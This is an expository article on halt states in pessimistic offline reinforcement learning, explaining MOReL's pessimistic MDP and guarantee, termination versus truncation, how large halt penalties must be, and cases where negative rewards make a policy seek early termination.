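# Halt states in pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, and what the trained policy does when deployment does not halt

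## Offline reinforcement learning and the ways an episode can end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, observes the new situation and acts again. The program aims to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Usually it learns by trial and error in the environment itself. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn a good rule using only a fixed log of past interactions, gathered while somebody or something else was in control.

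Some offline methods train the policy in a simulator built from the log, and end the simulated run with a heavy penalty as soon as it reaches a situation the log does not cover. The best known is MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020. The penalty guards against relying on the simulator where its predictions can't be checked. The real environment does not end the run there, so if a bump or a faulty sensor takes the deployed system into such a situation, the system has to keep acting. How the artificial ending affects the learned policy depends on how the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode.

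### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

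A run of the policy produces a series of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even if the run never ends. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. It equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state, or V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

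A warehouse robot, for example, might earn 1 for every step that begins in its marked lane and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. If its policy keeps it in the lane, V(lane) = 1 + 0.9 × V(lane), so V(lane) = 10. If somebody pushes the robot out of the lane and the policy needs one unrewarded step to steer back, V(outside) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the push lowers the value only from 10 to 9. Under a policy that keeps driving across the bare floor forever, V(outside) is 0.

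### Learning from a log

An offline learner receives a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, may be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several, and the learner may not have that information. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where hospitals hold records of what physicians did and how patients fared, but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

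To beat the behaviour policy, the learned policy must act differently from what is in the log, so the learner has to estimate what would have happened under choices that nobody made. How well it can do this depends on dataset support, meaning the states and actions that the log covers. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as supported in a state if its frequency there exceeds a small threshold. A state absent from the log has no supported actions, so an instruction to keep to supported actions gives no guidance there.

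A new policy also visits different states from the ones in the log, so the learner fits its estimates on one population of states and uses them on another. This is called distribution shift. Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to show how much harm it can do. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every logged state, and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can run its own policy and get correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, and leaving aside an added constant, that is 100 mistakes against one. These are worst cases. The gap arises because the policy has some chance of leaving the familiar states at every step, and once it has left, it has no training to bring it back, so its errors can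 continue until the run is over.

### Learned models and how policies exploit them

A model-based method first uses the log to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. It then trains the policy on rollouts, which are simulated runs inside that model. This is attractive because fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, and because rollouts can combine pieces of experience that never occurred together in the log. But the model's predictions are only as good as the data used to fit it. An online learner discovers a false prediction when it tries the action, but an offline learner cannot explore to correct the model, as He (2023) points out in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

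These errors matter more than random ones would, because training raises the model's predicted return and so favours policies that reach places where the model is too optimistic. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose the robot's log also contains an express lane in another part of the warehouse, where each step earns 3. A model with no data on what happens when the robot turns out of its own lane may predict that it lands in the express lane. Staying there for ever is worth 30, so turning off at once has a predicted return of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, against 10 for staying in its own lane. On the real floor, the robot that turns off drives across bare concrete and earns nothing more, so its return is 1.

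*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy is better than another under one model and worse under the other, as in this example. The paper proves that, with finitely many states and actions and a set of candidate policies rich enough to vary continuously, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking must reverse some pair, unless one of the two rankings rates all policies equal. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies does not prevent such reversals.

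Some of these reversals are harmless because the two policies have nearly the same value, so the paper also bounds the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in next-state probabilities over all states and actions, measured as total variation distance. At γ = 0.9, the bound is about 100δ. For δ = 0.01 that is 1, compared with a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000δ, which for the same δ is 100, the entire range of possible returns. The bound is rough, and the true reversal may be much smaller. But δ is the error at the worst state-action pair, and the error at a pair outside dataset support can easily be far more than 0.01.

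Exploitation need not be severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planning method that uses a learned model. It compared the method's predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences across three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper tentatively attributes this to the method predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Levine and colleagues describe a similar remedy for policy training, which is to start short rollouts from logged states so that errors have less time to build up.

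According to *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models with human feedback, the typical response to exploitation is pessimism, which means penalising visits to states where the model is uncertain or keeping the policy close to the data. A halt state is a drastic form of that penalty because it removes everything that could have happened afterwards.

### Two ways for an episode to end

Some tasks come in episodes. A game, for example, ends in a win or a loss, and the next one starts from the beginning. Other tasks, such as keeping a power plant stable, continue indefinitely. Whether a task is episodic or continuing depends partly on how it is described. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the pole-balancing problem, in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. The episodic version gives a reward of 1 for each step before the pole falls, and the fall ends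 the episode. The continuing version gives a reward of −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, and the pole is set upright again after each fall. In both versions, the return is highest when the pole falls as late as possible.

A single formula can cover both tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely by using an absorbing state, which leads only to itself whatever the action. An episode that ends is then an endless run that enters an absorbing state with zero reward and stays there. An absorbing state can also have a nonzero reward, and a halt state is an absorbing state with a low reward.

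Practical training also cuts episodes short for convenience. The software may reset a simulated robot after 1,000 steps simply to gather more varied experience from a fresh starting point. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library for reinforcement learning environments that has separate signals for termination and truncation. Termination depends on the state reached, usually success or failure, and no further reward follows it. Truncation happens when a time limit runs out. The episode could have continued, so the algorithm must still estimate the reward that would have followed. OpenAI Gym, the library's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two.

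Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, a car loses nothing by crossing the line so fast that it would hit the wall a moment later. If the finish is a truncation, the best policy drives more slowly and safely, as though the race continued.

The distinction between termination and truncation affects the update target. After each transition from s to s′ with reward r, a typical algorithm moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards a target y. If the episode continues, y = r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is also an estimate. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The algorithm also bootstraps if the episode is truncated at s′, but if the episode terminates there, V(s′) is 0 and y = r.

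Suppose the robot starts a step in its lane, receives a reward of 1, and ends the step outside the lane. The training code can treat that transition in three ways. The halt state in the example gives a reward of −2 per step forever, so its value is −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20.

| Treatment of the step out of the lane | Value used for the next state | Update target |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 1 |
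| Halt state | −20 | 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17 |
| Truncation, with an accurate estimate | 9 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

Only the truncation target depends on what lies outside the lane. With the halt state, the target is −17 whether the lane borders a strip of harmless floor or an open stairwell.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows in a small experiment how much the choice of target can change a policy. The environment was a grid of cells with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move had a reward of -1, and staying in place had a reward of 0. Every episode began in a random cell and ended at a goal or after three steps. One learner treated the three-step limit as a real ending and had no access to the clock. Its policy always headed for the nearest goal, even from cells where three steps could not reach it.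 A second learner, which was given the remaining time, went for the nearest goal when time allowed and otherwise stayed put. That is the right policy if the world ends after three steps. A third learner treated the limit as a truncation and headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best plan when time is unlimited. It could learn this from episodes of at most three steps because bootstrapping passed value from cell to cell across many episodes.

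The same contrast appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When Pardo and colleagues showed the learner how much time remained and treated the time limit as a true end to the episode, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained distance, and the resulting fall came too late to reduce its reward. When the learner instead bootstrapped at the time limit, training on episodes of a few hundred steps produced a policy that could hop for at least a million steps.

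Pardo and colleagues conclude that an algorithm should bootstrap at every early ending that the environment did not cause, not only at time limits. By that rule, leaving the logged area should count as truncation, since nothing in the warehouse stops when the robot does so. But they add that bootstrapping needs reliable value predictions, which normally come from sufficient exploration. They suggest, for instance, stopping an episode as soon as it enters a well-known state and using the value already learned there. A halt state instead stops the episode on entry to an unknown state, where the learner has no trustworthy value and cannot collect the data to learn one. Pessimistic methods that halt deliberately add to the model an ending that the environment does not have, because the learner cannot obtain the accurate figure in the last row of the table.

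That is a defensible choice for deciding whether to leave the lane, but it leaves open what the policy has learned to do when the robot is already outside. A deployed neural-network policy still outputs an action for whatever state it receives, including states in which every training rollout stopped. Ni and colleagues observe that conservative methods rarely train a policy explicitly on states outside the data, and that it may be brittle there as a result.

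## How MOReL builds its halt state and what its guarantee covers

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for an idealised version of their method but run their experiments with a practical version built from neural networks. The two versions treat the halt differently, so the proof does not fully cover the policies in the experiments.

### From the log to a pessimistic MDP

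MOReL first fits a dynamics model P̂ to the log. Kidambi and colleagues assume the learner already has the reward function, though it could also learn the function from the log.

The learner then needs a detector that labels every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones is at most a chosen number α, and unknown otherwise. This distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event, so it lies between 0 and 1.

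Whether a pair is labelled known depends on what the learner can guarantee, so the model may happen to be accurate at an unknown pair. A pair missing from the dataset can still be known if there is enough data close to it. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls MOReL the canonical method of its kind but equates unknown pairs with pairs missing from the dataset. This simpler reading leaves out the model's ability to generalise.

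With the labels in place, the learner builds the pessimistic MDP. It adds a single state, HALT, and changes the transitions and rewards as follows:

P̂ₚ(HALT | s, a) = 1, if (s, a) is unknown or s = HALT
P̂ₚ(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a), otherwise

rₚ(s, a) = −κ, if s = HALT
rₚ(s, a) = r(s, a), otherwise

Every unknown pair therefore always leads to HALT, and HALT is absorbing. Finally, MOReL searches for the policy with the highest return in this altered model. It can use any planning or reinforcement learning algorithm, and the analysis only requires that the resulting policy's return is within some margin ε of the best possible in that model. Two older algorithms, E3 and R-MAX, had already divided states and actions into known and unknown, but they did this for learners that could still explore, and not to make those learners pessimistic.

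The paper's prose gives an unknown pair itself a reward of −κ, but its formula gives the pair its ordinary reward r(s, a) and starts the penalty one step later, in HALT. In the warehouse robot example, with κ = 2 and γ = 0.9, if turning out of the lane is an unknown pair, it is worth −17 under the formula, as in the earlier table, and −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20 under the prose definition.

The difference is r(s, a) + κ, which is small compared with the total penalty when γ is close to 1. It matters more if the learner also has to estimate the reward function, because the formula then credits the policy with a predicted reward for (s, a) that the logged data may not support.

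### The theorem and its terms

The theorem compares a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP with its return in the real environment. Let J(π, M) be the expected discounted return of policy π in the real environment M, and let J(π, M̂ₚ) be its return in the pessimistic MDP. Rewards lie between −R and R. The theorem sets κ = R, so HALT is worth −R / (1 − γ), the lowest return possible. For every policy π, it states that

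J(π, M̂ₚ) ≤ J(π, M) + start + model
J(π, M̂ₚ) ≥ J(π, M) − start − model − halt

where

start = 2R / (1 − γ) × D(ρ₀, ρ̂₀)
model = 2γR / (1 − γ)² × α
halt = 2R / (1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

The upper inequality is the safety guarantee. It implies that the real return is at least the pessimistic return minus the start and model terms. The lower inequality limits how far the pessimistic return can fall below the real one.

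To show the sizes of the terms, this example uses R = 1 and γ = 0.99, so returns run from −100 to 100. The start term depends on D(ρ₀, ρ̂₀), the total variation distance between the true distribution of starting states and the one estimated from the log. A distance of 0.01 makes the term equal to 2 points of return.

The model term is 19,800α. It equals 198 for α = 0.01, almost the whole range of 200, and about 20 for α = 0.001. Unlike the error in the bound from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, α covers only known state-action pairs, because no rollout continues past an unknown one.

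The halt term depends on E[γᵀ], where the hitting time T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair in the real environment. If the policy never reaches one, T is infinite and γᵀ is 0. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches its first unknown pair at step 100 has E[γᵀ] = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and a halt term of about 73. If it always does so at step 500, the term is about 1.3. If it does so at step 100 in one run out of ten and never in the other nine, the term is about 7.

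The halt term depends only on when the policy first takes an unknown pair, so a policy that strays for one step and returns has the same halt term as one that strays at the same moment and never returns. Kidambi and colleagues compare this with a measure that adds up γᵗ over every step t at which the policy takes an unknown pair. If the policy strays only at step 100, the two measures agree. If it stays outside from step 100 onwards, the sum is a hundred times larger when γ = 0.99. The hitting time gives a tighter bound because it ignores whether the policy recovers.

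The theorem also limits the learned policy's loss relative to the best possible policy to at most ε, plus twice the start and model terms, plus the best policy's halt term. MOReL can therefore do badly if the best policy depends on pairs the log does not cover, and a worst-case example in the same paper shows that no offline method can do much better. In a finite environment with enough logged runs, however, every pair the behaviour policy takes becomes known, so the behaviour policy's halt term vanishes. The learned policy is then at least about as good as the behaviour policy, with high probability.

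In NeurIPS's public reviews of *MOReL* (2020), a reviewer asked why anyone should choose α above 0 when the theorem seems to favour the smallest value, and noted that with α = 0 the detector would label everything unknown. Lowering α shrinks the model term, but it also makes the detector label more state-action pairs unknown, so policies reach one sooner and the halt term grows.

### Why the bound survives a crossing

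The proof uses an intermediate process that has HALT in the same places as the pessimistic MDP, but follows the real environment's transition probabilities at known state-action pairs and keeps the true starting states.

The first comparison runs the policy in both the pessimistic MDP and this intermediate process, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each known pair, the two runs separate with probability at most α, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most αt. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 2R per step. Summing γᵗ × αt × 2R over all steps gives the model term, and a mismatch in the starting states gives the start term.

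The proof then compares the intermediate process with the real environment. Their runs are identical until the policy takes an unknown pair. After that, the intermediate process collects −R at every step, a total of −R / (1 − γ), while the real environment can yield at most R / (1 − γ). The gap is at most 2R / (1 − γ), and discounting it to the start of the run multiplies it by γᵀ, which gives the halt term. The upper inequality needs no halt term because no real reward is below −R, so the intermediate process never collects more than the real environment. This argument works whether the penalty begins at the unknown pair or one step later.

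Nothing in it depends on what the policy does after the first unknown pair. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a bump will throw the warehouse robot out of its lane after ten rewarded steps, and that no action outside the lane is known. Rewards lie between −2 and 2, κ is 2, γ is 0.9, and the penalty starts at the unknown pair. Three policies that behave identically inside the lane then have these returns:

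| What the policy does outside the lane | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Return on the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Steers back in one step | −0.5 | 9.7 |
| Drives on across the bare floor | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Drives into a stairwell and loses 2 at every step | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bound holds in all three rows because the pessimistic return already includes the worst possible outcome after the bump, which is the stairwell. After the crossing, the theorem guarantees only that the return will be no lower than the minimum, which is true of any policy, even a random one. Planning in the pessimistic MDP gives no reason to prefer the policy in the first row.

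The guarantee also requires HALT to be at least as bad as anything that can happen in the environment. If HALT gave −1 per step in this example, the pessimistic return would be 3.0, above the −0.5 return of the policy that ends in the stairwell.

Some disturbances never enter the training rollouts. The model can omit a push that occurs once in a thousand steps, and the state-action pair where it occurs can still count as known with α = 0.001. The policy then trains as though the push did not exist, although the theorem allows for the resulting loss through its model term. If a sensor starts to fail only after the log is complete, the deployment environment differs from M, and the theorem does not apply.

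### The practical version

Checking directly whether a pair is known would require the true next-state probabilities, which are unavailable in a complicated environment. In the experiments, Kidambi and colleagues instead train four neural networks to predict the change in state. The networks start from different random weights and process the training data in different orders. They should make similar predictions where the log has plenty of data. The disagreement at a pair is the largest distance between any two of the four predictions.

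Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold at the mean disagreement across all logged pairs plus β standard deviations. They tune β upwards from 0 in steps of 5, up to the value where the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the log. At β = 0, even a logged pair counts as unknown if its disagreement is above average. Another NeurIPS reviewer called this definition of the detector ad hoc and worried that results might be unstable if they depended on the setting. Four networks trained on the same log can also agree on the same wrong prediction, so low disagreement does not establish the α in the theorem.

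When a rollout reaches a pair above the threshold, the software ends it and gives it one large negative reward. Kidambi and colleagues call this truncation, but in Gymnasium's terms it is termination. The penalty is the lowest reward in the log minus an amount they chose from 30, 50, 100 and 200. They subtracted 50 for Hopper and 100 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Rollouts that never reach an unknown pair last 400 steps for Hopper and 500 for Ant.

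In the theory, by contrast, the penalty repeats at every step forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT would have a value of −100. The Hopper rule would give a single penalty of −51 if the lowest logged reward were −1. A policy trained with this penalty may still learn to avoid unknown pairs, but the penalty is not as bad as the worst possible outcome, so the proof's lower bound on the real return no longer follows.

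Kidambi and colleagues also chose their settings by running policies in the benchmark's simulator, which serves as the real environment. They did not train on those runs, but a hospital or factory with only logged data could not tune the method this way.

### What the experiments showed in 2020

The main experiments used four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each had five datasets of a million steps. A partly trained policy collected the data, with varying amounts of random behaviour added in four of the five datasets. MOReL had the best average return in 12 of the 20 settings, and the next best method did in 5. Those 12 included every Ant and Hopper setting but no HalfCheetah ones. The figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper.

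MOReL averaged 64.42 over 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark that scores a random policy as 0 and an expert as 100. The runner-up, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), averaged 54.85. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log and uses no dynamics model.

MOReL's return depended on the quality of its data. It fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant when the logs came from an untrained random policy instead of a half-trained one.

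To isolate the effect of pessimism, Kidambi and colleagues ran the same planner in the learned model with no detector and no halt. This version often matched the best earlier methods. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its real return could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, as model exploitation would cause. With the halt, real returns rose almost steadily. The return in the pessimistic MDP followed the real return closely and never exceeded it by much.

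Another test on Hopper varied the threshold. The penalty was zero, so reaching an unknown pair only ended the episode. The returns are averages over the last 100 of 1,000 training rounds.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the log | Return in the pessimistic MDP | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
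| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halt | 3,656 | 2,810 |

At multiples up to 1, the pessimistic return stayed below the real one, which is consistent with the theorem even though a zero penalty does not meet its conditions. At higher multiples, the pessimistic return exceeded the real one. Very strict thresholds also produced poor policies, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to abrupt endings making the planner's search harder.

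In the strictest setting, the policy earned 767 more reward in the real environment than in the pessimistic MDP. Some of the difference probably came from reward collected after points where a training rollout would have stopped. But a threshold that strict also marks some state-action pairs in the dataset as unknown, so the difference is weak evidence about how the policy performs in unfamiliar states.

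None of these experiments examined that question directly. Kidambi and colleagues report average returns over whole runs. They did not place a robot in an unknown state and watch what it did, count how often a trained policy took unknown state-action pairs in the real environment, or report reward separately before and after the first unknown pair. A high average could come from a policy that never left the known region or from one that left it and happened to stay upright.

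### The halt state in recent work

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a recent version of the halt in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their dynamics model gives each combination of state, action and next state a number called an energy. Training lowers the energy of logged transitions and raises it for transitions that are close to the logged ones but not among them. To predict what follows a state and action, the model searches for a next state with low energy. If the lowest energy it finds is above a threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown and the rollout stops.

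The update target at such a pair is then the immediate reward. Fang and colleagues describe this as a MOReL-style MDP whose absorbing state has a reward of 0. They claim that a policy's value in this MDP never exceeds its real value, but their proof only bounds the size of the difference. Because they allow negative rewards, the claim fails whenever the real return after crossing the boundary is negative. For a robot heading into the stairwell, the halt would be worth 0 and the real future −20. Their software also raises any negative estimate of the next state's value to 0, so the learner cannot value any future lower than halting, even one that would really be worse.

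Their bound on the learned policy's loss is looser than MOReL's in one respect. It uses the probability that the best policy ever takes an unknown pair, without discounting for when that happens. If the best policy is certain to take its first unknown pair at step 500, with γ = 0.99 and R = 1, this adds 200 to their bound and 1.3 to MOReL's.

The method also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at state-action pairs where the rollout continues, and its rollouts last at most five steps. On medium-quality D4RL data, removing the halt lowered the score from 107.0 to 93.5 for Hopper, from 92.7 to 89.5 for Walker2d and from 76.9 to 73.6 for HalfCheetah. Removing the penalty but keeping the halt lowered the scores much further, to 69.3, 66.0 and 54.9, so the halt was the less important safeguard in this combination. The preprint is unfinished, with a placeholder where its conclusion should give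 the size of the improvement, so its results need independent confirmation.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) compares its own model with a standard pessimistic planner for small environments, which is closer to MOReL's theory. The planner fixes the value of every state-action pair absent from the log at the lowest possible return, as MOReL's proof does from the first unknown pair. Where the log records a real ending, the planner sets the future value to 0, which separates real endings from those that stand in for missing data.

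Other methods keep the detector but drop the halt state. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents NEUBAY, which trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the largest disagreement on the logged data. It adds no penalty and treats the stop as a truncation, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, so it relies on its estimates of the value beyond the stop.

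Ending a rollout with a value estimate works only if the estimates do not get too much weight. When Ni, Derman and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of logged disagreement, rollouts ended sooner and the estimates got more weight. The average score on the same 12 D4RL tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the typical failure was severe overestimation of value. A halt avoids this by replacing the estimate with a fixed low value.

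MOReL remains a standard reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, still presents it beside MOPO, a method from the same year that reduces the reward where the model is uncertain. But MOReL no longer appears in recent score tables. The D4RL comparison by Ni, Derman and colleagues lists fifteen rival methods, with a best average of 83.6, but not MOReL. Fang and colleagues, who report an average of 80.8 for their own method, also omit it. MOReL's 2020 average of 64.42 is not directly comparable with the scores in these tables, because MOPO averaged 36.58 in MOReL's comparison and 70.3 in both recent ones.

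## When a halt state teaches avoidance

A halt changes what a policy does in known states by lowering the value of every action that might lead out of them. The policy avoids the halt only if some other action then has a higher value. That depends on the halt's value, how soon and how often the policy would reach it, and how much reward the policy can get by staying in known states.

### A robot with two speeds

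Suppose the warehouse robot can choose its speed. In its lane, the known state K, "fast" gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 0.05 chance of slipping out of the lane. "Slow" gives 0.8 and never slips. The floor outside the lane is a single state, U, where every state-action pair is unknown, so a rollout that slips halts. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the halt gives the minimum, −1, at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving in U is therefore worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

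Driving slowly forever is worth 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the robot always drives fast,

V(K) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × V(K) + 0.05 × V(U))

which gives V(K) = (1 + 0.045 × V(U)) / 0.145. With V(U) = −10, fast is worth 3.79, so the trained policy drives slowly and stays out of U.

The robot would stay slow even without the penalty. If the halt is worth 0, driving fast is worth 6.90, still less than the 8 for driving slowly. Ending the episode is enough because the robot loses all the reward it would have earned later in its lane. The two speeds are equally good when U is worth 3.56, and any halt worth less than that keeps the robot slow. If the floor outside is really worth more than 3.56, the robot would earn more reward by driving fast.

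Without a halt, V(U) would be whatever the model predicted. If the model predicted the express lane from the earlier example, V(U) would be 30 and fast would appear to be worth 16.2.

All of this assumes the model predicts the slip. A log with 50 fast steps has about an 8 per cent chance of containing no slip. A model fitted to such a log could rate driving fast at 10, and the policy would then drive fast however severe the halt was.

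### How large the penalty must be

The robot halts as soon as it slips. In other tasks, a policy can make leaving the known region unavoidable long before it leaves, and collect reward in the meantime. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty must be in that case. Their learners can still explore, and an engineer specifies the unsafe states in advance. But those states are absorbing and give a fixed reward of −C per step, as HALT does, so the calculation also applies here.

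A state is irrecoverable, in their terms, if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it ends in an unsafe state. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop in time. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the unsafe state follows within H steps. The most an unsafe action can then offer is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −C forever. The least a safe action can offer is the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe action is always worth more if

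(r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ) / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives the following thresholds.

| Longest delay before the halt, H | C must exceed | Value of the halt at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | −11 |
| 50 steps | 0.65 | −65 |
| 200 steps | 6.46 | −646 |

The threshold rises steeply because discounting shrinks a distant penalty but leaves the rewards before it almost intact.

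MOReL's theorem sets the penalty at R, which is 1 in this example and is large enough for delays of up to 68 steps. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 per step for 200 steps and then halts, while another gives 0.7 per step forever and never leaves the known region. If the halt state gives a reward of −1 per step, the first route is worth 73.2 and the second 70, so the planner picks the first, even though it is certain to leave the known region. The theorem still holds, because it gives a lower bound on the return and does not restrict where the policy goes. If rewards range from −R to R, a penalty of R is below Thomas and colleagues' threshold for any delay of one step or more.

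A halt penalty can also fail to prevent fast driving when slips are rare. If the robot's chance of slipping is 0.01 instead of 0.05, driving fast is worth 8.35 even with the halt valued at −10, so the policy drives fast. Preventing this would require a halt value below −14.2, or below −214 if the chance of slipping were 0.001. Risking a halt for a steady gain is optimal when the halt is rare enough, so no fixed penalty rules out every risk.

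MOReL's practical version applies a single penalty instead of a repeated one. In the table's setting, that penalty has to match the whole value in the last column, so the 50 that Kidambi and colleagues subtracted for Hopper would be enough for a delay of about 40 steps.

Thomas and colleagues extend their result to learned models. Their idealised model predicts a set of possible next states that must contain the true one, and the planner values each action by the worst state in its set. If at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Far from the data, the set has to be large, so there may be no such action, in which case the guarantee does not hold.

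The tested version was less cautious. It averaged over several models, because taking the worst case hampered exploration, and it looked ten steps ahead. On four simulated robots, it matched the returns of several model-free safety methods and had far fewer safety violations.

*ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), gives a penalty for tasks with random outcomes and no discounting, in which every run ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. Their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

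min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D / C}

Here C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of a safe ending, measured at the state where the change matters most. The comparison has to leave out equally safe policies, or C would be 0. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. The penalty therefore needs to be larger when the task is longer or the policy has little influence over the outcome.

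The test case is a chain of four states in which each step gives a reward of −1. The goal is two steps from the start and the unsafe state is one step away. When outcomes are certain, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2. The best policy goes to the goal if the reward for the unsafe state is below −2, but if that reward is −1, it goes straight to the unsafe state because the trip is shorter. As outcomes become more random, C falls towards 0 and the required penalty grows without limit.

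Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows. Some higher rewards can do the same, although they state that any higher reward makes the policy unsafe whatever the other rewards are. If the goal is one step away and gives a reward of 1, for example, a policy will choose it over an unsafe state that gives −0.5, which is above the formula's value of −1. The value is better understood as protection against the least favourable rewards. In the two-speed example, a halt worth 0 was enough.

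Larger penalties also made the learner take longer to settle on a policy in a small grid with a lava square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the learner set the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values it had estimated so far. A method like MOReL could apply this rule inside its model, but the model's errors would then carry over into the estimates.

### When the policy seeks the halt

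A halt worth 0 deters the robot only because staying in the lane is worth more than 0. With the signs reversed, the reward per step is −1 for driving fast and −0.8 for driving slowly. Driving slowly now has the higher reward per step and still never causes a slip, but it is worth −8, while driving fast is worth −1 / 0.145 = −6.90. The policy drives fast because slipping is the only way to stop losing reward. If the halt is worth −10 instead, driving fast is worth −10, which is less than −8, so the policy drives slowly again.

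MOReL's theoretical penalty prevents this reversal because it makes halting worth no more than any other future. When rewards are negative, neither Fang and colleagues' zero-reward halt nor termination without an added penalty prevents it.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) included a test for the problem in *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human data. The learner can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step has a reward of 1 in the task EarlyTerm+, so the best policy never ends the episode early. In EarlyTerm−, the reward is −1 per step, and the best policy ends the episode at once.

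The test is for imitation learning, where the algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Many implementations give terminal states a value of zero, so the sign of the inferred reward can determine whether the policy continues or ends the episode, regardless of what the expert did. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of one algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. On a task where survival is the goal, the first two would look better than they are.

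The same reversal appears in the theory of idealised agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can sum to less than 1, and Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, the shortfall is equivalent to adding a death state with a reward of 0.

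With rewards between 0 and 1, death is then as bad as the worst possible life. If the rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0, death is as good as the best possible life, and the paper proves that an agent that knows its environment will seek death. The shift matters because some policies can escape the later rewards by dying. In a task that never ends, it would lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

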